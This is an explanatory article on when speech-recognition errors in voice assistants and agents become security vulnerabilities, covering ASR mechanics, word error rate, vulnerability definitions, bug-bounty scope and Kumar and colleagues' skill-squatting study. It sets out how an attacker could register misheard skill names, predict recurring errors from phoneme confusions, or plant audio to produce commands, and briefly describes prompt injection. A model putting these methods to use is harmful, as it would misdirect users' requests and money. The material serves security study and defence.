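# When Speech Recognition Errors Become Security Vulnerabilities

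## How a spoken request becomes text and then an action

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer. The model that does this is called a speech recogniser, and the text it produces is called a transcript. People use speech recognisers to dictate letters, caption videos and give commands to machines. The newest of these machines are voice agents, which carry out spoken requests by calling other software.

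A misrecognition is any difference between what a person said and what the recogniser transcribed, including words that appear in the transcript when nobody spoke. In a caption this is usually a nuisance, but in a voice agent other software acts on the transcript, so a wrong word can send money to the wrong person or open the wrong application. Whether the error is only bad service or also something an attacker can exploit depends largely on where it enters and what happens after it.

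### The path of one request

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) uses the request "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride" to illustrate how Amazon's voice assistant works. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, has an Alexa skill, which is a third-party application that a user opens by saying its name.

The microphone turns sound into a stream of numbers. A small model on the device, the wake-word detector, constantly checks that stream for one phrase, such as "Alexa". When the detector's score passes a threshold, the device starts sending audio to Amazon's servers. Raising the threshold makes the device less likely to start up on words that sound like its name, but more likely to make people repeat themselves.

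On Amazon's servers, a recogniser turns the audio into the text "ask Lyft for a ride". Software finds the skill name in that text and reduces the rest to an intent, a label such as "ride request" defined by the skill's developer. Amazon sends the intent to Lyft's server, which replies with how many minutes away the nearest driver is, and Amazon sends that reply to the loudspeaker. Lyft's server works from the intent and has no recording to check, so it has no way to detect a word the recogniser got wrong.

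Until April 2017, users had to enable a skill on their account before using it, much as they would install an app on a phone. Amazon then dropped this requirement, so users could open a skill just by saying its name. From then on, the transcript alone could determine whose software received the request.

Voice agents in 2026 often use a large language model (a model trained on text to produce more text) where Alexa used fixed patterns. The language model chooses a tool, such as a payment service, and fills in the details the tool needs, like the payee, the amount and the address. Choosing the tool seems to be easier than filling in the details. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) audited three published reports on such systems. In one report, the system scored 82.5% on picking the right tool but got the whole call right only 33.0% of the time. Mishearing may not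 explain the whole gap, but the paper also cites work that traces failed calls to misheard values.

At some point in this chain, the system can no longer revise its guess about what someone said, because it has stored the guess, built a plan on it or turned it into a request that is ready to run. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call this point the commitment boundary. The Lyft request reaches it when Amazon sends the intent to Lyft. Some newer agents can reach it before the speaker has finished the sentence, because they begin interpreting speech as it arrives.

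### How a recogniser settles on a word

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another. "Wet" and "what" differ in a single phoneme, the vowel. In ARPAbet, a set of 39 phonetic codes for General American English, they are written W EH T and W AH T. "Coal" and "call" (K OW L and K AO L) also differ only in the vowel.

A recogniser typically cuts the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at different pitches in each. By the figures in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 of these steps. The part that separates two similar words may last only a few steps, so a slammed door or an echo can easily cover it.

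So the sound often leaves more than one word possible, and sometimes it cannot decide the matter at all: "sail" and "sale" have the same phonemes. Recognisers therefore combine the acoustic evidence with expectations about which words are likely. The recognisers of the 1980s to the early 2010s did this with two models that engineers trained separately, as IEEE's *Automatic speech recognition* describes. An acoustic model estimated how well the sounds fitted a given string of phonemes, and a language model estimated how likely a given string of words was. The recogniser looked for the words that made the product largest:

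P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker says "coal" and the sound is twice as probable if the word was "coal" as if it was "call". If "call" is a hundred times as common in requests of this sort, then "call" is fifty times as probable overall, and the recogniser writes "call" even though "coal" fits the sound better.

Many present recognisers do both jobs in one neural network, which writes the transcript a few letters at a time. Each new piece depends on the recording, X, and on everything the network has already written:

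p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∏ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

Because its output depends on earlier text, the recogniser favours words it expects to come next. Engineers often add a separate language model, because written text is far more plentiful than speech with a matching transcript. This model rescores the recogniser's best candidates, and a weight, λ, sets how much its scores count. Both the dependence on earlier text and the added model improve transcripts on average, but they can also lead the recogniser to produce fluent, plausible text from audio that barely supports it, or to replace a rare word the speaker said with a common one.

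### With a transcript or without one

Voice agents now come in two main designs. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a language model works from the transcript. In the other design, a speech encoder converts the audio into lists of numbers, and another layer converts these into the form the language model takes as input, so a transcript isn't required.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on attacks that a particular person's voice sets off, attributes the continued popularity of cascades to convenience, because developers can replace one part without changing the others and can use any text model. However, the transcript leaves out any information that isn't in the words. If a child, a stranger and the account owner each say "send it to Joan", the language model receives the same four words. The direct design keeps information about who is speaking available throughout.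 This could improve security by letting the model refuse a stranger's order, but it could also let the model treat one person differently from everyone else.

A model that receives a speaker's voice does not necessarily make much use of the acoustic information in it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests that erased acoustic information inside two models and measured how far their scores fell. On MELD, a test of recognising emotion in natural dialogue, the drop was 3.1% for Ultravox and 18.0% for Qwen2-Audio. The paper concludes that both models leave most of the available information unused, though two models are a small sample and newer ones may do better.

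With the direct design, an investigator may also have no transcript to check. If a cascade mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", the transcript shows the error, whereas a direct model may leave only the wrong action as evidence. Xu and colleagues describe this as trading visibility for richer input, a loss that a model can reduce by producing text alongside its speech. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) go further in *Back to Basics*, arguing that developers should keep an explicit transcript as a safeguard even where a model could manage without one. That seems right for any agent that spends money, though a transcript from a separate recogniser has errors of its own.

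### Kinds of error, and how to count them

A substitution replaces one word with another. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a customer who wants a package sent to "fifteen Oak Street", but the assistant hears "fifty". A deletion drops a word, as when "do not send it" becomes "do send it". An insertion adds a word, as when "delete" becomes "delete all". Tay and colleagues use this last example to explain why it is dangerous for a recogniser to complete a sentence that the connection has cut short.

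A recogniser can also insert whole phrases that nobody said, which researchers usually call hallucination. For example, someone might say "turn off the lights" just before a vacuum cleaner runs for ten seconds, and the recogniser adds "and thank you all for coming" to the transcript. False activation happens earlier, at the wake-word detector. If someone mentions "a Lexus", the detector might mistake it for "Alexa", and the device then sends the next part of the conversation to the recogniser as a request.

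The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate. It counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) in the shortest set of edits that turns one text into the other, and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a user says the ten-word sentence "please send fifteen dollars to Joan for the lunch today", and the transcript reads "please send fifteen dollar to Joan for lunch today okay". "Dollar" is a substitution, the missing "the" is a deletion and "okay" is an insertion. Three errors over ten words give an error rate of 30%. The table compares this transcript with three others.

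| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| please send fifteen dollar to Joan for lunch today okay | 3 | 30% | $15 to Joan |
| please send fifteen dollars to Joan for a lunch today | 1 | 10% | $15 to Joan |
| please send fifty dollars to Joan for the lunch today | 1 | 10% | $50 to Joan |
| please send fifteen dollars to John for the lunch today | 1 | 10% | $15 to John |

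The last three transcripts have the same error rate, but one error is harmless, one changes the amount and one changes the payee. The transcript with the highest error rate still has the correct amount and payee. The formula gives "the" and "fifteen" equal weight. Jurafsky and Martin note that most researchers would like a measure that gave important words more weight, but that nobody has found one that suits every use.

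Two other properties of the word error rate matter for security. The rate counts insertions, so it can exceed 100% when a recogniser adds enough words that nobody said. It is also undefined when nobody has spoken to the device, because N, the number of words spoken to it, is zero. The usual measure of accuracy therefore excludes false activations.

Some researchers now score meaning separately from ordinary errors. When Tay and colleagues tested Nova 2, a commercial recogniser, on Chinese speech with English mixed in, its ordinary error rate was 33.7%. Its hallucination rate, which measures changes in meaning, was 68.4%.

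### How accurate recognisers are now

Speech recognisers are very accurate on good recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public comparison that covered 86 systems by 27 March 2026. The best average word error rate was 5.42% on short English recordings and 7.32% on recordings longer than 30 seconds. These figures include meetings and financial calls as well as audiobooks, so they do not measure accuracy on clean speech alone. They also average over speakers, which hides differences between groups. Some of the researchers work for companies whose recognisers appear in the ranking, but the scoring scripts are public and anyone can rerun those for the open systems.

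Speech recognition makes more errors when there is background noise and the speaker is farther away. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then used simulation to place the same speech in furnished rooms with background noise. For the 15 leading systems, the mean word error rate on the original recordings was 4.4%, and none exceeded 5.4%. The mean rose to 10.1% when the speech was at least 14 decibels above the noise, 20.5% at 8 to 12 decibels, and 41.3% at 6 decibels or less, where the best system's rate was 28.4%. Two small versions of OpenAI's Whisper, outside the leading group, reached 117% and 137% in the loudest noise because they filled the noisy stretches with repeated phrases and made-up sentences.

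Most of those rooms are simulated, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, so independent confirmation of the numbers would be useful. A comparison with a real office provides a partial check. The mean rate was 29.0% with echoes measured in that office and 27.7% in a simulated copy of it. The test also leaves out commercial systems that run only on their owners' servers.

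Tay and colleagues did include several of those among the seven systems they tested in early 2026. In English, the seven had an average error rate of 4.1% on clean read speech and 19.9% on conversation. When the researchers inserted short bursts of noise between stretches of the conversation, the average rose to 87.6%.

The result for very short clips is the most relevant to voice commands. On English utterances of fewer than six words, the length of commands like "stop", "next" or "call John", the seven systems had error rates between 38.7% and 73.9%. Some of these systems already have successors, which may do better. But the recordings do not seem to be the main problem, since people who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an error rate of only 4.7%.

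## What makes an error a vulnerability

A speech recognition error matters for security when someone other than the user can cause it or benefit from it, and the system then does something its owner would not have allowed. Error rates of 40% or more on short commands make a voice assistant frustrating, but they do not by themselves give anyone a way to attack its users. Security engineers have defined such vulnerabilities in several ways, and they disagree about whether accidents count.

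### Usability, safety and security

A usability failure only wastes the user's time or frustrates them. For example, an assistant sets a timer for fifty minutes instead of fifteen, and the user sets it again. A safety failure unintentionally injures someone or causes serious damage. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A system has confidentiality if only authorized people can read its information, integrity if only authorized people can change that information or give it commands, and availability if it works when its users need it.

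*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation or operation "that could be exploited to violate the system's security policy". A security policy is a set of rules about who may do what. For a voice assistant, one rule might be that only the account owner can order a payment, and another might be that a request meant for a bank goes to that bank.

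Companies often leave such rules unwritten. The CVE Program assigns the ID numbers that engineers use to refer to publicly known vulnerabilities. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, a vulnerability can violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", so breaking an unwritten rule can count. Behaviour with no security impact should not count. An impact could be, for example, that an attacker gains access to something or that the target becomes less available.

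An older CVE definition, which appears on both NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page and Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, describes a vulnerability as a "weakness in the computational logic (e.g., code)". That wording fits speech recognition poorly because a recogniser learns from recordings, so no line of code is at fault when it writes "fifty" for "fifteen". The 2026 rules avoid this problem by referring to weaknesses in a product, and they forbid refusing an ID solely because the technology is AI.

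The disagreement about accidents is more serious. *Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects more than a dozen definitions from the institute's publications. Several cover weaknesses that someone could exploit or "accidentally trigger". One, "the inability to withstand adversity", is broad enough to cover almost any failure.

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) describe an incident in Oregon in which an Amazon Echo recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts. Nobody had attacked the device. Under the NIST definitions that include accidents, whatever weakness caused this was a vulnerability, because it led to a breach of confidentiality. Under Shirey's definition, it would be a vulnerability only if somebody could have caused the incident on purpose or taken advantage of it. Shirey's definition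 is more useful for studying what an attacker gains from misrecognition, since the broader definitions would count many serious errors as vulnerabilities even when no attacker is involved.

### Failing by chance and failing on purpose

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts two kinds of computer. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, fails by chance. A program for it has to work despite random errors and mistakes (Schneier, 2001, *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*). Satan's computer is controlled by an opponent and may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

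Anderson and Needham wrote about networks on which an opponent can alter messages. The programs they discussed were cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of messages that use encryption to identify people and approve transactions. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet one had an error that nobody noticed for 12 years. Another error lasted 17 years in a protocol that Needham had helped design.

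One of their examples comes from a large British bank, which wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the bank's main computers were busy overnight. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A thief changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Random damage to the strip would almost never have produced another customer's account number, so testing with scratched cards would probably not have revealed the problem.

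The same contrast applies to misheard names. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant offers 20,000 applications and mishears one in every 1,000 requests for a popular one. If each error were equally likely to produce any of the 20,000 names, a million requests a day would send any particular application one stray request every 20 days:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.05 a day

Now suppose that 90% of these errors produce the same wrong name, and a thief publishes an application under it. The thief receives 900 requests a day:

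1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.9 = 900 a day

Both cases can have the same word error rate, so measuring average accuracy is not enough to determine whether a recogniser is secure.

The thief has less power than the opponent described in Anderson and Needham's "Programming Satan's Computer". The recogniser would have made the same errors anyway, and the thief only decides where they lead. An attacker who plays altered sound to the microphone or tampers with the training recordings comes closer to that opponent, because they also choose the errors.

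Whether a recognition error is a vulnerability depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. A stranger in another country may be able to publish an application but not play a sound in the victim's kitchen. A visitor can play a sound there, but if the assistant obeys any voice, the visitor gains nothing from a misrecognition because they can simply say "unlock the front door". Anderson and Needham similarly note that one of their repairs might be overkill if an attacker who can manipulate the network could take over a session that has already started.

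### The argument and its premises

The case for treating misrecognition as a security danger goes as follows:

1. Some misrecognitions are predictable, or an attacker can cause them.
2. An outsider can control what the wrong words lead to.
3. The system acts on the wrong words with the user's authority, that is, with the permissions the user has given it.
4. The user does not notice in time to prevent the harm.
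5. Therefore, such misrecognitions are vulnerabilities.

The conclusion applies only when all four premises are true of the same error. A predictable error in a music player and an unpredictable one in a banking agent would not together create a vulnerability. A reader can accept the argument and still think that very few errors meet its conditions.

Speech recognition errors may be less predictable than the evidence suggests, because much of it comes from recordings of single words. People usually speak to assistants in phrases, and the surrounding words help a recogniser choose correctly. Developers also replace their models, so an attacker's list of errors may soon be out of date. Kumar and colleagues argue that many of Alexa's errors are predictable, but they also found that Alexa could interpret the same audio file differently on different occasions. Researchers could settle how predictable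 the errors are by playing whole commands from many speakers to successive versions of a recogniser and counting how often the same wrong words recur. For errors that an attacker causes, they would need to test whether the altered sound still works through a loudspeaker in an ordinary room.

The premise of control fails for most errors, because the wrong words trigger no action. If a recogniser writes "Harbour Blank" for "Harbour Bank" and no application has that name, the assistant finds nothing to open. A company can try to stop attackers from registering such a name by refusing names that sound too much like existing ones. The best way to test this premise is to try to register a confusable name on a current system and see whether the company accepts it. An attacker who can make a recogniser write "unlock the front door" doesn't need to register anything, because those words are already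 a command.

The premise about authority fails for much of what assistants do. Playing the weather forecast requires hardly any permission, and more sensitive requests may require a second check. In Kumar and colleagues' example of the American Express application for Alexa, a user who asks for a transfer must first sign in on a phone if they haven't already. A misheard name cannot move money from that account by itself, but it could lead the user to a false sign-in page.

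But *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020) notes that an Alexa account can hold the user's location, phone number and payment information, and that outside applications can request permission to access account data. Assistants can also control heating and home security devices. To decide whether the premise is true of a particular system, someone would have to list everything the system will do based on a transcript alone, without a PIN, login or confirmation.

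Users often notice errors because an assistant that answers aloud reveals many of its mistakes immediately. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) argues that hearing the answer is little protection against a deliberate imitation. It cites earlier work in which most Alexa users could not distinguish genuine applications from malicious ones, and notes that speech has no good equivalent of a web browser's padlock icon. A timed experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could give people realistic tasks, misdirect some of their requests and record whether they notice before the action becomes irreversible.

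The argument may not need the premise about noticing. If a weakness lets a thief take someone's money, it is a vulnerability by Shirey's definition even if the victim finds out a minute later. Noticing matters more for how much damage an attack does, and can prevent the damage altogether when the action is slow or the user can cancel it.

Someone could accept every premise and still reject the argument's conclusion that the vulnerability is in the recogniser. They could say that everyone knows recognisers make errors, and that the vulnerability is in whatever treats the output as an order. Testing whether changes to the surrounding software stop the attack, while the recogniser keeps making the same errors, would settle the question.

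### Three views of where the fault lies

Some AI developers treat wrong output mainly as a quality problem. When OpenAI started its bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws, it excluded what it called model safety issues. TechTarget reported in 2023 that OpenAI excluded them because they are not individual bugs that a developer can fix directly. OpenAI was writing about the output of its models in general, but the reasoning also applies to speech recognition, where an engineer can't correct a single line of code to stop "coal" from becoming "call". More and better training data can reduce such errors but not eliminate them, and a security report for every misheard word would be useless.

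This is a good reason not to handle each error as a separate bug, but attackers may still be able to exploit the errors. Whether a weakness exists does not depend on how easily a developer can repair it. The CVE Program tells its members to assign IDs whether or not a fix is available.

Kumar and colleagues treat recognition errors as part of the attack surface, the set of places where an outsider can try to affect a system. They compare skill squatting, in which an attacker registers the name that Alexa mistakenly transcribes, with the older practice of registering misspelt web addresses. The older practice relies on users' typing mistakes, but skill squatting can catch users who say the right name, because the recogniser makes the mistake. On this view, a list of a recogniser's frequent errors is useful to an attacker. The evidence that anyone has used such a list is weak. Kumar and colleagues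 tested their attacks only in a developer environment and found no clear evidence of deliberate squatting in Amazon's store.

Hooda and colleagues blame much of the problem on the software that trusts the transcript. "Capital One" and "Capitol Won" sound identical, so even a perfect recogniser could not tell which application the user wanted. Better accuracy, they write, "will not solve this problem". They object that Alexa opens applications the user has never approved, and that these applications lack a secure identity, which would prove who made them in a way an impostor could not copy. Websites have certificates for this purpose, and Android apps have digital signatures. Anderson and Needham had similarly concluded from their protocols that a message should state explicitly whom it concerns whenever its meaning depends on that.

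To test their view, Hooda and colleagues built a defence that does not change the recogniser. It uses a person's web and phone activity to work out which applications they want, then disables others with similar names. In live tests, the number of wrong openings fell from 17 to zero for the applications it had selected. This is good evidence that the surrounding software can prevent misdirected requests, at least when the error is in an application's name. Hooda and colleagues still list recognition errors among the causes.

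The CVE Program has a rule for a similar problem, where one product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE ID. If it can't, the vulnerability gets a single ID, however many products it affects.

An agent can use an imperfect transcript fairly safely if it shows the payee and amount on a screen and waits for the user to approve them. An agent that pays immediately would have a vulnerability of its own. A recogniser that writes "unlock the front door" while the people in the room hear only music is harder to use safely. If the agent asks for a spoken "yes", the attacker may be able to supply that too. Hooda and colleagues' view therefore seems right for mistranscribed names and amounts, but less convincing for errors that an attacker causes.

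### Three invented cases

If someone asks for a song and the assistant plays another with a similar title, that is a usability failure. Nobody has gained access to anything, and the user can ask again.

The case becomes less clear if a musician learns how the assistant usually mishears the title of a hit and releases a track under the misheard title to collect the royalties. An outsider then controls which track the error leads to and profits from it. This would be a vulnerability if the music service had a rule, even an unwritten one, that a request for one artist must not earn royalties for another. Fraud seems a better description, but reasonable people could disagree. If a CVE Program member cannot reach a clear decision after a serious effort, the program's rules favour assigning an ID.

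In another case, a user asks for Harbour Bank and the assistant opens a similarly named application, published by a hobbyist who offers facts about harbours and does not know that bank customers are reaching it. The error only confuses the user, but it is already a vulnerability because a thief could have published an application under the same name and asked users for their account numbers.

Finally, someone falls in the kitchen and asks the assistant to call an ambulance, but the recogniser transcribes the request incorrectly and the assistant does nothing. This is a safety failure and may have the worst outcome of the three. By Shirey's definition, it is a vulnerability only if somebody could exploit the weakness behind it, for example by deliberately making the assistant miss the request.

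Whether the error counted as a vulnerability would depend partly on how the attacker caused it. Drowning out the victim's voice with loud noise resembles jamming a radio signal. The CVE Program says jamming should not count as a vulnerability, although a failure to include common defences against it may. A faint sound that removed only the word "ambulance" from the transcript would be a much stronger candidate, because it would exploit a particular weakness in the recogniser. A company that fixed only vulnerabilities could leave the accidental version of this failure in place, even though it might kill someone.

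### When nobody has exploited the weakness

A weakness that nobody has exploited can still be a vulnerability, since Shirey's definition covers anything that someone *could* exploit. The flaw in Needham's protocol existed for 17 years before anyone noticed it. However, "could" must mean more than that an attack is imaginable. The CVE Program expects reasonable evidence before it assigns an ID, and a product that was never publicly available should not receive one. A successful attack on a laboratory model is therefore a reason to test the products people use, but it doesn't show that those products have the same weakness.

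Shirey also says an owner might tolerate a vulnerability if the attack is very difficult or the attacker has little to gain. Attacks become likely when they are easy and well understood and the system has many users. Smart speakers already had many users in 2018, when analysts expected total sales to pass 75 million by the end of the year.

The lack of clear evidence of deliberate squatting has two plausible explanations. Criminals may find it easier to steal passwords by email, in which case the practical danger is small. Or attacks may be going unrecognised, because a victim who reaches the wrong application may blame the assistant. Records of real requests could help distinguish these explanations, but the companies that run the assistants control those records.

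An error can also become a vulnerability without any change to the recogniser. After Amazon stopped requiring Alexa users to enable applications, for example, a misheard name could open one they had never chosen. The CVE Program accounts for some changes of this kind by letting its members treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as new vulnerabilities.

### What bug bounties accept

AI developers generally exclude wrong output from their security programmes unless it leads to more serious harm. Google (2023) listed hallucinations and factual errors in a person's own session as out of scope. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model follows as an instruction, was in scope if it secretly changed a victim's account or affected a tool whose responses were used in decisions that directly affected other users. In 2025, Google started a separate reward programme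 for AI flaws, with payments of up to $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that this programme also excludes hallucinations and other content problems.

OpenAI's rules have followed the same pattern. As of July 2024, its page on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, excluded the content of model responses unless it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact". A separate policy on assigning CVE IDs to flaws in OpenAI's products covers threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability but excludes model behaviour such as hallucinations.

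That distinction is hard to apply when a model's output directly triggers an action. If an agent transcribes "Joan" as "John" and sends the money to John, the mistake is model behaviour and also affects the integrity of a payment. A researcher who reported it would have a stronger case with proof that an outsider could cause the error or collect the money.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty for problems that pose a real risk without qualifying as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text makes a victim's agent take a harmful action or reveal private information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Reports of other potentially harmful actions by an agent must show "plausible and material harm". A misheard payment instruction could qualify under the second rule even if nobody attacked the agent.

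It is less clear whether the first rule covers speech, because OpenAI refers to text from an attacker, but in skill squatting the victim speaks the words. If OpenAI applied the 50% threshold to misrecognition, whether an attack met it would depend on whose voices the researcher tested, because an error might occur for nine in ten speakers from one region and almost nobody else.

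## Which recognition errors can be predicted

An attacker who can't alter the sound reaching a microphone has to rely on errors the recogniser already makes, and can prepare only for those that recur. Kumar and colleagues measured how often Alexa's errors recurred. Their data are from January 2018 and consist of single words, but the same method works on any recogniser that returns a transcript.

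### Sending each recording fifty times

Alexa did not transcribe audio files for outsiders, but it could pass the literal text of a request to a skill. Kumar and colleagues therefore built a skill called "Record This", which returned the text it received. Their program opened the skill, submitted recordings one at a time and logged the replies.

The recordings came from the Nationwide Speech Project, which Ohio State University led to study American speech. It includes 60 speakers, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions: the Mid-Atlantic, the Midland, New England, the North, the South and the West. Each speaker read 188 words, such as "mice", "bait", "alfalfa" and "nectarine". That should make 11,280 recordings, but the total in the paper is 11,460.

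The researchers sent each audio file to Alexa 50 times because it sometimes returned different text for the same file. They collected 572,319 transcripts in 24 hours, excluding 681 requests that got no reply. Of these transcripts, 394,715 (about 69%) were correct.

Accuracy varied widely between words. Alexa recognised "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" correctly every time, but got 9% of the words wrong every time, including "bean", "coal" and "lung". The hardest words tended to have one syllable, which gives a recogniser little sound to work with, though Alexa recognised "good" correctly 99.9% of the time.

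### Frequent errors and consistent errors

Kumar and colleagues gave each word two scores. The first was its error rate, the share of its transcripts that were wrong. The second was the share of those errors in which Alexa returned the most common wrong word.

"Boil" and "unadvised" show why both scores are necessary. Alexa never transcribed either word correctly, so both had an error rate of 100%. But 94.3% of the errors for "boil" were "Boyle", while "unadvised" produced 147 different errors, including "an advised", "i devised" and "hundred biased" (the median word had 15). An attacker could prepare for "Boyle", but no single name would match even half the misheard requests for "unadvised".

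Splitting each score at 50% sorts the 188 words into four groups:

| Error rate | Share of errors taken by the most common error | Number of words | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Below 50% | 106 | 56.4% |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | 40 | 21.3% |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | 18 | 9.6% |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | 24 | 12.8% |

The first and last percentages are shares of words, although the paper's introduction describes them as shares of Alexa's errors. The 24 words in the last row probably account for at least a fifth of all the errors, because Alexa misrecognized each one more than half the time.

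An attacker who registers one wrong name receives this many requests:

captured requests = requests × error rate × share of errors that produce that name

Suppose users make 100,000 requests for an application and Alexa gets 5% of them wrong (these figures are invented). A name that accounts for 0.1% of those errors would receive 5 requests, and one that accounts for 90% would receive 4,500.

For any of the 24 words, the same formula gives more than 25,000 captured requests in 100,000, since both scores are above one half. Kumar and colleagues treated only these words as targets, but the 50% cut-off is a convenience and probably excludes other words useful to an attacker. The invented application that loses 4,500 requests has a low error rate, so its name would fall among the 40 words that Alexa usually gets right, yet 4,500 customers might be plenty for a thief imitating a bank. A word that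 is always misheard, and becomes the same name 45% of the time, would lose 45,000 requests, which is more than some words in the last row might lose.

The two scores also combine all 60 speakers, so an error rate of 50% could mean that Alexa fails half the time for everyone, or that it always fails for 30 people and never for the other 30. An attacker would capture the same number of requests in both cases, but in the second could choose whom to target. Kumar and colleagues did find errors that mainly affected one region or gender.

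### Why the same wrong word comes back

The slides from Kumar and colleagues' conference talk list all 24 words. Grouped by the causes given in the paper, they are:

| Cause | Spoken word → most common error |
|---|---|
| Same sounds, different spelling (8) | sail → sale, sell → cell, calm → com, con → Khan, main → Maine, boil → Boyle, outshine → Outshyne, accelerate → Xcelerate |
| One phoneme different (10) | rip → rap, lung → lang, wet → what, bean → been, dull → doll, coal → call, luck → lock, dime → time, sweeten → Sweden, loud → louder |
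| Compound split in two (2) | superhighway → super highway, outdoors → out doors |
| Misspelling (1) | preferably → preferrably |
| No cause found (3) | mill → no, full → four, earthy → Fi |

In 11 of the 24 cases, Alexa seems to have identified the right sounds but written them differently. Writing "out doors" for "outdoors" hardly matters in a dictated letter, but it can matter a great deal if a system finds applications by the spelling of their names. Identifying sounds more accurately would not prevent the homophone errors. A recogniser could often avoid them by using context, but a request like "open Sail" provides very little.

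The ten one-phoneme errors are closer to what people usually mean by mishearing. Seven swap one vowel for another, two swap "d" and "t", and one, "louder", adds a sound at the end.

The researchers listened to the recordings of "mill", "full" and "earthy" and found nothing in the sound to explain the errors. An attacker wouldn't need an explanation, since counting the transcripts would show that "mill" usually becomes "no".

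### Predicting errors for words without recordings

Many applications have invented or unusual names, such as "Uber", and an attacker may have few recordings of people saying them. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for confusions between phonemes, which can apply to any word. If Alexa transcribes "luck" as "lock", it may also transcribe "duck" as "dock".

Their method compares the phonemes of a spoken word with those of the transcript. For example, Alexa transcribed "absentee" as "apps and t.":

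| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | AE | B | S | AH | N | | T | IY |
| Transcribed | AE | P | S | AH | N | D | T | IY |

The program first lines up the two rows so that as few phonemes as possible differ. It then attributes any extra phoneme in the transcript to the phoneme before it, so it records that N can become N D. Finally, it checks the spoken phonemes that still have no match. The only one here is B, which sits between two matched pairs, so the program records that B can become P. If the alignment doesn't show which phoneme caused the error, the program records nothing. For example, "consume" and its transcript "film" share only the final M, so their other phonemes could line up in many ways.

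To predict errors for a new word, the program replaces each phoneme with every phoneme that Alexa has confused it with, and keeps any result that is an English word. For example, the phonemes of "should" are SH UH D. Alexa sometimes confuses UH with OW, and SH OW D is "showed", so the program predicts that Alexa may transcribe "should" as "showed".

The researchers tested this on recordings from Forvo, a website where volunteers upload pronunciations. The program made predictions for 12,869 words outside the original 188, and the researchers again sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. The predictions were correct for 3,606 words. The paper reports this as 28.8%, but 3,606 out of 12,869 is 28.0%.

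This result is weaker evidence than the test on the original words. A word seems to have counted as a success if any observed error matched any prediction, even once in 50 attempts, so the predicted error may not have been the most common one. About 68% of the words in the Forvo collection also had only one speaker, so we can't tell whether errors on those words recur for other people. A comparison with random phoneme swaps would help show how much the list of confusions contributes. Still, the model could help an attacker even if most of its predictions are wrong, because it shortens the list of names worth testing.

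### Names and repeated errors in current recognisers

Kumar and colleagues doubted that their list of Alexa's errors would carry over to other recognisers, but current systems do seem to make stable errors of their own. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recognisers, mostly commercial services, in October and November 2026. When the researchers replayed recordings a week later, the results were nearly identical.

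That is good evidence that a given recording keeps producing much the same transcript, at least for a week. It is weaker evidence that different people produce the same error, because one team member read all 106 main English messages. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, but they have released their English recordings and the transcripts.

Some of the recurring differences are harmless. Qwen3-ASR, an open recogniser, spelled out 68% of the numbers that should have been digits, such as "seven" for "7". Number formats and near-misses such as "request" for "requests" made up a third to a half of the wrong words, depending on the system. Names made up only 3% to 5%.

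Every system still transcribed names correctly somewhat less often than other words. Deepgram had the largest gap, with 81.4% of names correct and 91.1% of other words. This was the only gap that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In a quiet room, no system had a statistically significant gap.

A recognition error is more useful to an attacker if it keeps turning a name into the same wrong name. *KeyASRBench* (2026), a test of whether recognisers preserve whole phrases, gives the example of "Claude Code", Anthropic's programming tool. Three recognisers wrote "Cloud Code", while three others got it right. "Claude" and "cloud" differ by one vowel sound. This is only an illustration and doesn't show how common such errors are, but an attacker who registered the wrong name could catch users of several recognisers.

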